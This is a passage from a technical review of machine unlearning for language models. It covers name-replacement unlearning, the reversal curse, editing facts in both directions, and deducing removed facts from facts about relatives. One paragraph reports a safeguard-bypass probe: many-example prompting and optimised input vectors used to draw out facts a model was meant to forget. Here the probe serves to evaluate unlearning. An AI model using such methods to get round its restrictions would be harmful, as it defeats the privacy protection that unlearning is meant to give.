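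### Swapping the name of a real person

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to individual people in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*. One of their examples is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a 19th-century German historian born in Rantzau. His Wikipedia page also contains facts about other things, such as Rantzau's location in Holstein. They wanted a model to lose the facts about Wattenbach and keep the rest, so they replaced his name but not the names of places or other people. This version doesn't need 1,500 distinctive terms.

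Training takes the following steps:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name in his Wikipedia page with another name, such as Paul Marston.
2. Give the altered text to the original model, with an instruction to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record the probabilities for each next token.
3. Wherever the page mentions Wattenbach, move any probability on "Paul Marston" back to the original name. Software that links names and pronouns to the same person finds these mentions.
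4. Repeat with other names, 20 in all, and average the results.
5. Train the model to match the averaged probabilities when it processes the original page.

If $\hat{p}_i$ is the prediction with replacement name $i$, the target for the next token $Y$ after the text $x$ is

$$\hat{p}(Y \mid x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\hat{p}_i(Y \mid x),$$

and training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities are from this target. Liu and colleagues derive the average from causal inference. They treat facts about Wattenbach as a hidden influence on both the text and its continuation, and remove that influence by averaging over what the facts might have been if he were someone else.

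Step 3 deals with the "my name is Jon" problem. Without it, a model trained with Donald Trump as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin gave Trump's full name when asked for her birth name. With only one replacement name, the model tends to give one made-up biography when it can no longer answer a question. Averaging over twenty names in step 4 spreads the probability over many birthplaces and jobs, so that none stands out and a reply such as "I don't know" can become the most likely. The replacement names were obscure because such names removed more information.

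### The Wikipedia-person test

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built Wikipedia Person Unlearning (WPU), which covers 100 real people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 2,000 views a month. The researchers left out celebrities because facts about them occur in too many documents to remove without harming the model. GPT-4 wrote questions from each page, and a question stayed in the test only if Llama 2 7B answered it correctly before unlearning. Each person needed at least four such questions. This left 476 questions about the 100 people, 1,826 about other things linked from their pages, and 493 about famous people.

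The main measure, unlearning efficacy, combines how little of the correct answer appears in the response with GPT-4's rating of how well the response avoids revealing the facts. Scores go up to 100, and a higher score means the response revealed less. On the task of forgetting two people, the method scored 86.4 and the 2023 method scored 75.9. Gradient ascent scored 88.3 but often produced gibberish.

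The two methods also led to different kinds of answers. With the 2023 method, the model described the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, while with the new one it replied that it couldn't find anyone of that name. Liu and colleagues report that the new method led to such replies for more than 90% of questions, although the rate is 84% in their comparison of two grading models.

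The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2023 method. Its code wasn't available, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own version and left out the reinforced model, the only part that didn't depend on a list of terms. Their version with one replacement name and the other improvements scored 87.1, slightly above the version with 20 names. Averaging mainly reduced the number of invented facts.

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using a single replacement name also produced a model closer to the one retrained without the forget set. Averaging over names made the probabilities flatter than the retrained model's. A developer therefore has to choose between averaging, which makes the model answer more often that it has no information, and a single name, which brings it closer to the retrained model.

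### Aliases and reverse questions

Liu and colleagues tested aliases on just nine of the 100 people. GPT-4 suggested the aliases and the researchers checked them. "Pepe Batlle", for instance, stands for the Uruguayan president José Batlle y Ordóñez. These are the efficacy scores for the same nine people:

| Method | Usual name | Alias |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| NPO | 77.3 | 77.6 |
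| 2023 method, without the reinforced model | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| One replacement name | 86.0 | 89.1 |
| Twenty replacement names | 84.1 | 88.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust to a change of name. Their evidence for this is limited because they checked that the original model could answer the questions using people's usual names, but give no scores for it using aliases. If the model never connected "Pepe Batlle" with the president's biography, it would score well on forgetting under that alias without any unlearning. This may be why the 2023 method did 14 points better on aliases than on the names it was trained to forget. Some aliases also appeared occasionally in the training pages, and both forms of the president's name include "Batlle".

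Reverse questions are a separate problem because the causal derivation assumes that the name comes first and the facts follow, as in most Wikipedia sentences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for a text such as "Germany is the birth country of", where Wattenbach's name is the answer and the prompt contains no name to replace. They suggest rewriting such texts in Wikipedia style, but that still trains the model to go from name to fact. WPU can't be used to test whether the rewriting would help, because GPT-4, which wrote its questions, was told to put the person's full name in every one.

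Their version for TOFU replaces the titles of the authors' books as well as the authors' names, so "Shale Stories" might become "Slate Tales". It also trains the model not to complete a name from its first part. For Valmesk, the method would replace *The Tin Cartographer* too, which might make it harder for the model to identify her from a description that mentions the novel. It would require a list of her works, and a missing title would cause the same problem as a missing alias.

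### Where the method stands now

Both papers report results for small models that are now old, mostly Llama 2 7B from 2023. The 2023 method is now used mainly as a baseline, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* found that instructing a model to forget could give results comparable to fine-tuning. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra training can still be worthwhile. They put up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the test question, a known way to get round a model's restrictions. The score of a model that had only an instruction to forget fell from 82.9 to 5.0, while their fine-tuned model stayed at about 87. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 75.8 when they instead added input vectors optimised to push it towards answering.

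*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) compared the 2023 method with three others on facts about invented families. The methods could remove a chosen fact, but they either left enough other facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of unrelated facts.

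## Facts recalled in one direction only: celebrities and their parents

Because of the reversal curse, a model may fail a reverse question about a person nobody has removed. A tester can then easily mistake a weakness the model already had for a successful removal.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb and asked GPT-4 who their parents were. GPT-4 answered 79% of the questions correctly, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in only 33% of the pairs. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son.

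The two percentages have different bases. The 79% is out of all the questions about parents, roughly 2,000. The 33% is out of only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction, so its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction. The 33% is also generous, because the researchers asked each question ten times and counted a single correct answer as a success. They did this because the question asked for any child of the parent, so GPT-4 might name the celebrity's sibling. The paper also gives a score of 28%, presumably the average for a single try.

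OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, which could have lowered its score on questions about parents. Berglund and colleagues therefore repeated the test on Meta's Llama 1 models, which had no such training, and found that these models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The researchers still call the result tentative, because they didn't know what texts any of the models had been trained on.

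When the person to be removed is a celebrity's relative, a model may answer the reverse question correctly but fail the direct one, even before any removal. For example, if that person is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, the direct question is "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", which GPT-4 failed. It correctly answered the reverse question, "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", whose answer is her name.

### The same failure with invented people

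To control what the model had learned, Berglund and colleagues also invented people and trained GPT-3 on short statements about them. For one group of 30 facts, every statement put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts had 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in case the model could learn from them that such statements are reversible.

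The researchers then tested the largest GPT-3 model with new wordings in both orders:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to the scoring, because a model is less likely to match a long description word for word than to match a name.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, if the right name had become more likely without becoming the top answer. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, across four sizes of model. A larger dataset of 40,000 statements didn't help either. GPT-3 could, however, reverse a statement given in the prompt rather than learned in training, and nearly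 every model scored 100% on that test.

These scores describe models from 2023 and earlier, and newer models do much better on reverse questions about real facts.

### Why the order of the text matters

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a sentence that consists of a name $N$ followed by a description $D$, the training loss is

$$-\log p(N) - \log p(D \mid N).$$

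The second term rewards the model for producing the description after the name. A reverse question needs $p(N \mid D)$, the probability of the name after the description, and the loss has no such term. Bayes' rule does connect the two:

$$p(N \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid N)\,p(N)}{p(D)}.$$

But nothing in the training ensures that the network follows this rule. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A but leaves its representation of B unchanged. They offer this only as a sketch. They also cite work by Grosse and others, who studied models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that training texts affected an answer far more if they mentioned the two things in the same order as the question.

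On this account, a model learns to recall a fact in reverse only from texts that state it in that order. Articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few texts start with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then mention her son. A very famous person is named first in many texts and second in many others, so the failure to recall facts in reverse may not show.

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the failure comes from the order of the names or from not understanding that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. They trained small models from scratch on invented families. After learning "A is the father of B", a model could answer "Who is the son of A?", though its training text never stated that B is the son of A. Accuracy on such questions, which use the inverse relation but still go from A to B, was above 95% under the best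 settings. It fell sharply when the question went from B to A. Training on text in both orders eased the problem, and a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order, didn't have it.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a different cause. They trained ordinary GPT-2-style models on facts in which each person was a single unique symbol instead of a name made of tokens. These models learned to reverse facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always comes first. Wang and Sun conjecture that a normal model forms one representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and does not link the two.

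If they are right, editing the subject representation, as Yamashita and colleagues do, may have little effect on reverse questions, because the model would produce the name from a representation that the edit did not change.

### Reverse questions in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the problem remains by testing 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question is whichever of two things comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the answer to a reverse question is the one that comes first. In an article about a person, the person usually comes first, so these terms mostly match the usage here, though the facts also cover many other subjects.

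The researchers first checked which facts each model had stored. They gave the model the article up to the point where a fact appears and counted the fact as stored if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed this test for 95–98% of facts. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions. This 9-point gap is much smaller than GPT-4's, but the two studies used different facts and scoring, so the decline can't be measured exactly.

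Thinking, in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers, nearly closed the gap. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which left a difference of 2 points. In a multiple-choice format with four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four.

Obscure facts showed a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Thinking added 11.3 points for the popular facts and 20.1 for the obscure ones. Even the least-viewed Wikipedia pages are about fairly prominent things, so the numbers for a private individual could be much lower.

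Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, in which the model stores the association in both directions but can't always retrieve it. If so, a wrong answer to a reverse question after a removal is weak evidence that the fact is gone from the model.

### One stored fact or two

The recall account does not explain how a model stores the fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models that no longer showed the reversal curse and found signs that they stored the fact separately for each direction.

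Two training methods are known to help models answer reverse questions. The first hides random words in a sentence and trains a model that reads in both directions to restore them. The second adapts this for ordinary left-to-right models, which see a copy of the sentence with some words hidden and learn to produce the full sentence after it. On the invented celebrities from the 2023 experiment, the first method reached 86.4% on reverse questions and the second 45.0%, while ordinary next-word training stayed near zero. Both scores fell to 0% when the training never hid the name, because the models then had no practice producing it from a description.

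Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and for its reverse. If a model stored one fact that it could recall in both directions, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they remained far apart. To look for a consistent step from a fact to its reverse, the researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to distinguish that step from the step to an unrelated fact. It couldn't do so for the left-to-right model. These tests used small models and would miss a non-linear link.

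Calderon and colleagues' results fit separate forward and reverse entries better than their conclusion suggests. Their test of whether a fact is stored runs in the direction of the Wikipedia text, so it detects only the forward entry. A model without a reverse entry would pass that test and fail the reverse question, and they would count this as a failure of recall. The multiple-choice results don't rule out a missing reverse entry, because the options contain the right name. A model asked which of four bands played its first concert at the Boardwalk club can go from "Oasis" to the Boardwalk without a reverse entry. Thinking could work similarly if the model generates candidate names and checks each one.

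The two accounts lead to different expectations about removal:

| | One stored fact | Two separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Removal deletes the fact in the forward direction | The reverse answer goes too | The reverse answer stays, if the model ever learned it |
| Removal only blocks the forward answer | A reverse question may still get through | A reverse question may still get through |
| The model failed the reverse question before removal | It may know the name anyway, and thinking may bring it out | It may have no reverse entry to remove |

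A tester could try to decide between them using facts that the intact model recalls in both directions without reasoning first. If the reverse answers disappear after a forward removal, the two directions probably share something. If the reverse answers survive, there may be two entries, or the removal may only have suppressed the forward answer. Research on editing examines what happens when a single direction changes.

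### Edits that stay in one direction

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built BAKE, a benchmark that tests edits in both directions. The version published in 2026 adds newer models and editing methods. In one example, the researchers edit a model to make Paris the capital of England. They then ask it which country Paris is the capital of (the forward test) and what the capital of England is (the reverse test). They kept an edit only if the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question, in this case London, so a failure after the edit can't be because the model could never answer questions of that kind.

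These are the scores for Llama 3 8B, as the share of tests in which the model gave the new answer:

| Method | Forward | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| WISE | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

ROME and AlphaEdit change the model's weights, and WISE keeps edits in an added memory. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, where models can reverse it more easily. The yes-or-no scores are hard to interpret because the right answer is always "yes", so a model that tends to agree would score well.

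After ROME edited a model to say that Geoffrey Chaucer wrote a Sherlock Holmes story, the model repeated this when asked about Chaucer but still answered Conan Doyle when asked who wrote the story. Xu and colleagues found that the average probability of the original answer to the reverse question barely changed under any editing method. They attribute the failure to how the model encodes the fact in each direction, not only to how it recalls it.

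BAKE is only indirect evidence about removal, because its reverse question is about England and the edit never targeted the fact that London is England's capital. A closer equivalent of a removal test would be to ask for the capital of France and see whether the model still says Paris. The model probably would, since forward edits had so little effect on reverse answers in general, but BAKE doesn't include that question.

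Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found the same separation in models that don't read only from left to right. They edited two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and tested them on BAKE. Forward edits to LLaDA succeeded 95.5% of the time, but its score on reverse questions barely changed, from 22.35% to 22.52%. Adding a reverse edit raised the score to 42.03%, and fitting the edit to several partly hidden versions of the sentence raised it to 63.24%. A forward edit alone was active at about 8% of its full strength during reverse questions, compared with 56% when a reverse edit was added.

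Even if a model can learn facts in both directions, changing a fact in one direction evidently isn't guaranteed to change it in the other, though it did in one set of experiments. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people each. For half the families, they left out every statement about who someone's father or mother was. The remaining statements, such as who was whose son, gave enough information to work these out. With little weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small, the models failed to do so. With more, some still failed, but others answered almost perfectly.

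Kim and colleagues found a particular structure in the successful models. Let $s$ and $o$ be the model's internal states for two people. For each relation, such as "husband", the researchers fitted a matrix $M$ so that the score

$$s^{\top} M o$$

was close to 1 if the relation held and close to 0 if it didn't. The same number can be written with the two people swapped, as $o^{\top} M^{\top} s$. So if $M$ stands for "husband", its transpose $M^{\top}$ should stand for "wife", and in the successful models it did. Both directions could then come from one structure.

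The researchers next edited only a model's statement of who a woman's husband was, then checked whether the model also named her as the new husband's wife and him as her children's father. These changes usually followed in models with the matrix structure but almost never in models with the reversal curse, where the edit itself still worked. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits carried over to related facts.

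Removing the forward fact from a model with this structure might therefore also remove the reverse answer. Kim and colleagues worked with models of about 200 million parameters and perfectly regular data, and they say nobody has yet established whether large pretrained models have a similar structure. BAKE suggests that Llama 3 8B doesn't have it for most facts. A developer removing a person should expect to treat the two directions separately.

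### Measuring reverse recall before removal

Suppose a developer removes three people by name, using a method that doesn't change the model's answers to reverse questions. A tester asks 50 direct and 50 reverse questions about each person. These numbers are invented.

| Person | Direct, before | Direct, after | Reverse, before | Reverse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist with a short Wikipedia page | 80% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
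| A famous novelist | 98% | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| The mother of a film star | 6% | 2% | 94% | 94% |

The model could hardly answer the reverse questions about the pharmacist even before the removal, so the low reverse score afterwards is not evidence for or against the method. A tester who measured only after the removal would record 2% and 4% for the pharmacist and might report that the removal worked in both directions, but the novelist's scores show that it didn't. For the film star's mother, the direct score is the uninformative one, and a test that always put her name in the question would miss her 94% reverse score.

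A benchmark made up mostly of obscure people would repeat this error on a larger scale. With nine pharmacists for every novelist, the average reverse score after removal would be 12.6%, so a method that did nothing would appear to work fairly well.

The usual remedy is to keep only questions that the model answered correctly before removal, as Liu and colleagues did for their Wikipedia people. For the pharmacist, that leaves two reverse questions out of 50, too few to support any conclusion. The selection also introduces a bias, because some of the correct answers will have been lucky and the model will miss some of those questions the second time even if it is unchanged. A tester can estimate this effect by asking the original model the selected questions again. The number of tries per question also has to be the same before and after removal, since a model is more likely to answer correctly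 at least once in ten tries than in a single try.

A baseline also prevents the opposite mistake. Guo and colleagues reported almost the same reverse score for LLaDA before and after a forward edit. Without the score for the unedited model, the score after the edit would look like a partial success.

Famous people are easier to test because their baselines are high, but results for them may not apply to the pharmacist. Models have probably learned about a famous novelist from many texts in both orders, so there is more to remove. It would be better to make the pharmacist's test more sensitive. Multiple choice would raise her baseline, but the options would include her name and could trigger the block that an open reverse question avoids. Letting the model think before it answers doesn't have that drawback. If thinking raised her reverse score before removal from 4% to 30%, the tester would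 have 15 questions on which the removal could succeed or fail.

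## Reaching a person through relatives and works: the family-relations tests

A relational question about Teodora Valmesk, such as "Where was the mother of the cellist Ruben Aske born?", doesn't contain her name or ask for it. Removal by name can fail on such questions in two ways. The model may identify her internally without processing her name, or it may keep enough facts about her relatives and books for someone to work out a fact it no longer gives. The family-relations tests measure the second kind of failure, and the evidence for the first is less direct.

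### Identifying someone without the name

The bridge entity in the question "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is Stevie Wonder. A model that answers without writing out its reasoning has to identify him inside its layers, and it can't do so before the last token of the song's title because it reads from left to right. Geva and colleagues found that, for direct questions, the early layers add related facts to the last token of a name. If the same happens at a song title, the singer's identity becomes available there only after several layers.

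The model then needs a fact about the singer. When a question names him, the early layers assemble such facts at the last token of "Stevie Wonder", but this question doesn't include his name. Information also never moves back to an earlier layer while the model computes its next token, so a model that identifies the singer in layer 20 has to retrieve his mother's name using layer 21 and above. If those layers don't hold the fact, the model will fail this question even though it can answer "Who is Stevie Wonder's mother?"

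The same reasoning applies to removal. Suppose a developer edits layer 15 so that the name "Stevie Wonder" no longer retrieves his biography. If the model identifies the singer from the song title by layer 10, and its activations there resemble those that the name produces, the edit may still work. If it identifies him in layer 20, the edited layer has already run, and any facts about him in later layers remain available. The argument is weaker for fine-tuning, which can change every layer, though the training examples are still mostly questions that contain the name.

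Only part of this account has been measured. Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues intervened on questions that contained the subject's name. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, come closer to the silent case. They asked two intact models for facts about people and things in the Harry Potter novels, and used a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate activations from an intermediate layer into likely words. Some of these words were names missing from the models' answers. When the researchers followed up those names as well, the number of usable chains of facts rose by 18% for Qwen3.5-27B and by 66% for Gemma 4 31B.

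So the middle of a model can contain a relevant person's name even when the model never mentions that person. Wang and colleagues used the names as leads for a search. They didn't test whether the model needed the names to reach an answer, or whether the names survived an edit. It is therefore an inference that a person the model identifies silently escapes an edit made at the name. A model may also answer without any bridge entity if its training data often mentioned the song and the singer's mother together.

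Written reasoning could change the outcome. If the model first writes that the singer is Stevie Wonder, his name becomes part of the text and can trigger the edit at the next step. Written reasoning helped models with reverse questions, but here it might make removal more effective, so a tester should try the questions with and without it.

### One family by hand

Even if an edit did catch every silent mention of a person, the model could still state facts from which a reader can deduce the missing one. Wu and colleagues, whose invented families came up earlier, distinguish two goals. Superficial unlearning requires only that the model stop giving the target fact. Deep unlearning also requires that nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. If $K$ is the set of facts in the model, $R$ a set of rules and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from the two, then removing the facts $U$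 deeply unlearns the fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R).$$

Suppose that Valmesk is married to Henrik Aske and has two children, Ruben and Liis. A developer wants a model to forget that she is Ruben's mother. The model has learned six facts:

1. Ruben's mother is Teodora.
2. Teodora's son is Ruben.
3. Ruben's father is Henrik.
4. Henrik's wife is Teodora.
5. Ruben's sister is Liis.
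6. Liis's mother is Teodora.

Removing fact 1 achieves superficial unlearning, but it can still be deduced in three ways. Fact 2 is the same fact in reverse. Facts 3 and 4 together imply fact 1 if a father's wife is always the mother, and facts 5 and 6 together imply it if siblings always share a mother. Deep unlearning therefore has to remove facts 1 and 2, one of 3 and 4, and one of 5 and 6. Four sets meet this requirement, such as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Each set is minimal, because putting back any one of its facts makes fact 1 deducible again.

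A forget set of questions containing Valmesk's name would probably include "Who is Teodora Valmesk's son?" It might well leave out "Who is Ruben Aske's mother?", and there would be no reason to include a question about Ruben's sister.

Wu and colleagues score a method by the share it removed of the minimal set it came closest to removing. They call this score recall, but "share removed" is clearer here because a higher value means the model has lost more, the opposite of recall on a route. A method that removed facts 1, 2 and 4 would score 75%, but the answer could still be worked out through Liis. The second score, accuracy, is the share of the other facts that the model still answers correctly.

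### Fifty-five facts, one at a time

Wu and colleagues created a four-generation family network in which each couple had one to four children. Every person had a birth year, a job and a US state of birth. The researchers trained four models until they had memorised the data, then picked five facts for each of 11 family relations. They removed these 55 facts one at a time, restarting from the trained model each time. For more than half of the facts, their search found between 6 and 17 minimal sets of facts to remove, and deep unlearning of a single fact could require removing more than ten.

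They compared gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a version of the 2023 Harry Potter method. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Each method has a setting that makes removal more or less aggressive. The table gives the accuracy that remained, averaged over the 55 facts, once the share removed had reached at least 80%:

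| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Harry Potter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

In the best result, removing one fact and most of its supporting facts also removed 23% of the model's other facts. When the model had to keep at least 80% of the other facts, gradient ascent removed 75% of a minimal set on Llama 2 and 73% on Llama 3. Superficial unlearning was easier, and gradient ascent achieved it with little loss of accuracy.

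Wu and colleagues conclude that no method deeply unlearned even a single fact while keeping the model useful. This conclusion is based on averages, so a method may have succeeded on some of the 55 facts. The test was lenient about partial removal, since a method that removes 80% of a minimal set leaves part of it in place, and one remaining fact can be enough to deduce the target.

With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 80% for birthplaces, jobs and birth years, but dropped to about 60% for family relations. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to how closely those relations resemble the target. If a real person asked for removal, the model would be more likely to make mistakes about other people's families than about their jobs.

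The low scores for the Harry Potter method are weak evidence about the original version. Wu and colleagues didn't replace any names and used only the part that compares a model with a more heavily trained copy. That part lowers the probability only of words that the extra training made more likely, so making it 100 million times stronger could not remove more facts.

Families in which every rule holds are also simpler than real ones. A later version of the paper adds real facts from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions. One step of deduction from these facts is enough to recover the target. The methods still either left the deduction possible or removed too many unrelated facts.

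### Leftover facts that only suggest the answer

In a real family, a father's wife may be a stepmother and siblings may have different mothers. The model may also have low confidence that Liis is Ruben's sister. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore dropped the fixed rules and took the model's confidence into account.

They worked with YAGO3-10, a public collection of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they picked 200 target facts that the model already knew. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and let it answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They counted a fact as retained if the model answered "yes" with an entropy of at most 1 bit. Entropy measures uncertainty, and 1 bit here corresponds to an even split between "yes" and one other answer. They then linked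 the retained facts into chains of up to three that connected the two entities in the target fact.

A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the target from these facts alone. The unlearning score is the average relative fall in this rating, so a drop from 5 to 2 scores 0.6. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score from the target fact by itself. These are four of their 40 results:

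| Model and method | Training examples | Target alone | With supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Sentences | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, NegGrad+ | Sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, NegGrad+ | Questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on facts the model should keep. The NegGrad+ rows show results from retraining the whole model, while the NPO rows show results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

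Including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them. These percentages can exaggerate the effect, because many of the methods had hardly removed the target. The first row, for example, shows a 94% drop from a score that was already poor. In the fourth row, by contrast, the supporting facts were no longer much help, but the model had also changed its answers to more than 80% of questions about things near the target.

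In one case, the researchers made a model forget that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The entropy of its answer rose from 0.252 to 1.127 bits, past the threshold at which a direct test would count the fact as removed. But the model still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and named that company as the building's owner. o4-mini inferred the forgotten fact from these two facts.

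The inference is only a good guess, since a company can own a building designed by someone else. But a good guess may be enough to compromise privacy. If a model no longer outputs that Valmesk wrote *The Tin Cartographer* but still connects her with the small press that published it and few other books, a reader can guess that she wrote it. The result therefore depends on how readily the judge guesses. Wei and colleagues had three PhD students rate 50 of the cases, and their average ratings correlated strongly with o4-mini's. People missed some connections when they had 50 to 100 facts to look through, and o4-mini missed some that needed several steps.

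Unlearning appeared more effective when Wei and colleagues set a high confidence threshold for the facts they counted, because this excluded lower-confidence facts that still helped with the inference. An auditor who ignores all low-confidence answers would also overestimate how well unlearning worked. The 200 facts cover many kinds of subject, with no separate score for people, so the size of the effect for a removed person is uncertain.

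### The weakest fact in a path

Wei and colleagues measured what the supporting facts give away. Wang and colleagues tried to remove as few of them as possible. They call a chain of facts that leads to the target a supporting path, and score it by its least certain fact. If $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, the confidence of path $P$ is

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t).$$

The reason is that someone who follows the path needs every fact on it. In the Aske family, suppose the model has these invented confidences:

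| Path to "Ruben's mother is Teodora" | First fact | Second fact | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the father | Ruben's father is Henrik: 0.9 | Henrik's wife is Teodora: 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Through the sister | Ruben's sister is Liis: 0.5 | Liis's mother is Teodora: 0.8 | 0.5 |

If unlearning lowers the model's confidence in the marriage from 0.6 to 0.15, the father's path also falls to 0.15, a reduction of 75%, even if the model remains 90% sure who Ruben's father is. Lowering that second confidence to 0.7 instead would not affect the path, because the marriage, at 0.6, would still be the weakest fact.

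The rule simplifies how evidence combines. If the two facts on the father's path were independent, the chance that both are right would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, a little lower than 0.6. The rule also treats each path separately, although two paths that both lead to Teodora give more reason to believe the answer than either path alone.

DUMIC starts at one end of the target fact. It prompts the model for related people and things, adds names decoded from an intermediate layer, and prompts the model again for how each is connected. It repeats this until some paths reach the other end, then uses a language model to discard the paths that don't support the target. The last step is a minimum cut, a standard calculation on networks. Each fact has a weight equal to the model's confidence in it, and the calculation finds the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path. In the table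 above, that set would be the marriage and the sibling relation, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 2.8 for all four facts.

### What cutting the paths achieved

Wang and colleagues took their facts from the seven Harry Potter novels, and many of these facts have nothing to do with family. With help from other language models, they extracted 4,122 relations between 1,862 people and things, and merged aliases such as Lily Evans and Lily Potter. For each of the two models, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths as targets. They then trained the model to forget the targets alone, the targets plus the cut, or the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found. For Qwen, these sets contained 100, 236 and 616 facts.

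The path score below is the average relative drop in path confidence. A path counts as completely broken if the model gets any fact in it wrong or answers "unknown". The other measure is the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and method | Measure | Targets only | Targets and cut | All supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Path score | 0.799 | 0.926 | 0.963 |
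| | Nearby answers | 0.885 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, NPO with retain set | Path score | 0.555 | 0.883 | 0.947 |
| | Nearby answers | 0.948 | 0.891 | 0.613 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent | Path score | 0.552 | 0.690 | 1.000 |
| | Nearby answers | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.000 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain set | Path score | 0.387 | 0.583 | 0.999 |
| | Nearby answers | 0.926 | 0.844 | 0.196 |

For all five methods the researchers tried on each model, the cut did better than removing only the targets. The perfect score for gradient ascent on Gemma is meaningless, because the model's reasoning score also fell to zero, and a model that answers every question wrongly has no intact paths.

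Some of the improvement came from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only forget set to 236 examples, its path score under gradient ascent rose from 0.799 to 0.871, more than half the way to the 0.926 achieved with the cut. For NPO with a retain set, the larger forget set accounted for about half the gain. The choice of facts also helps, but less than the main comparison suggests.

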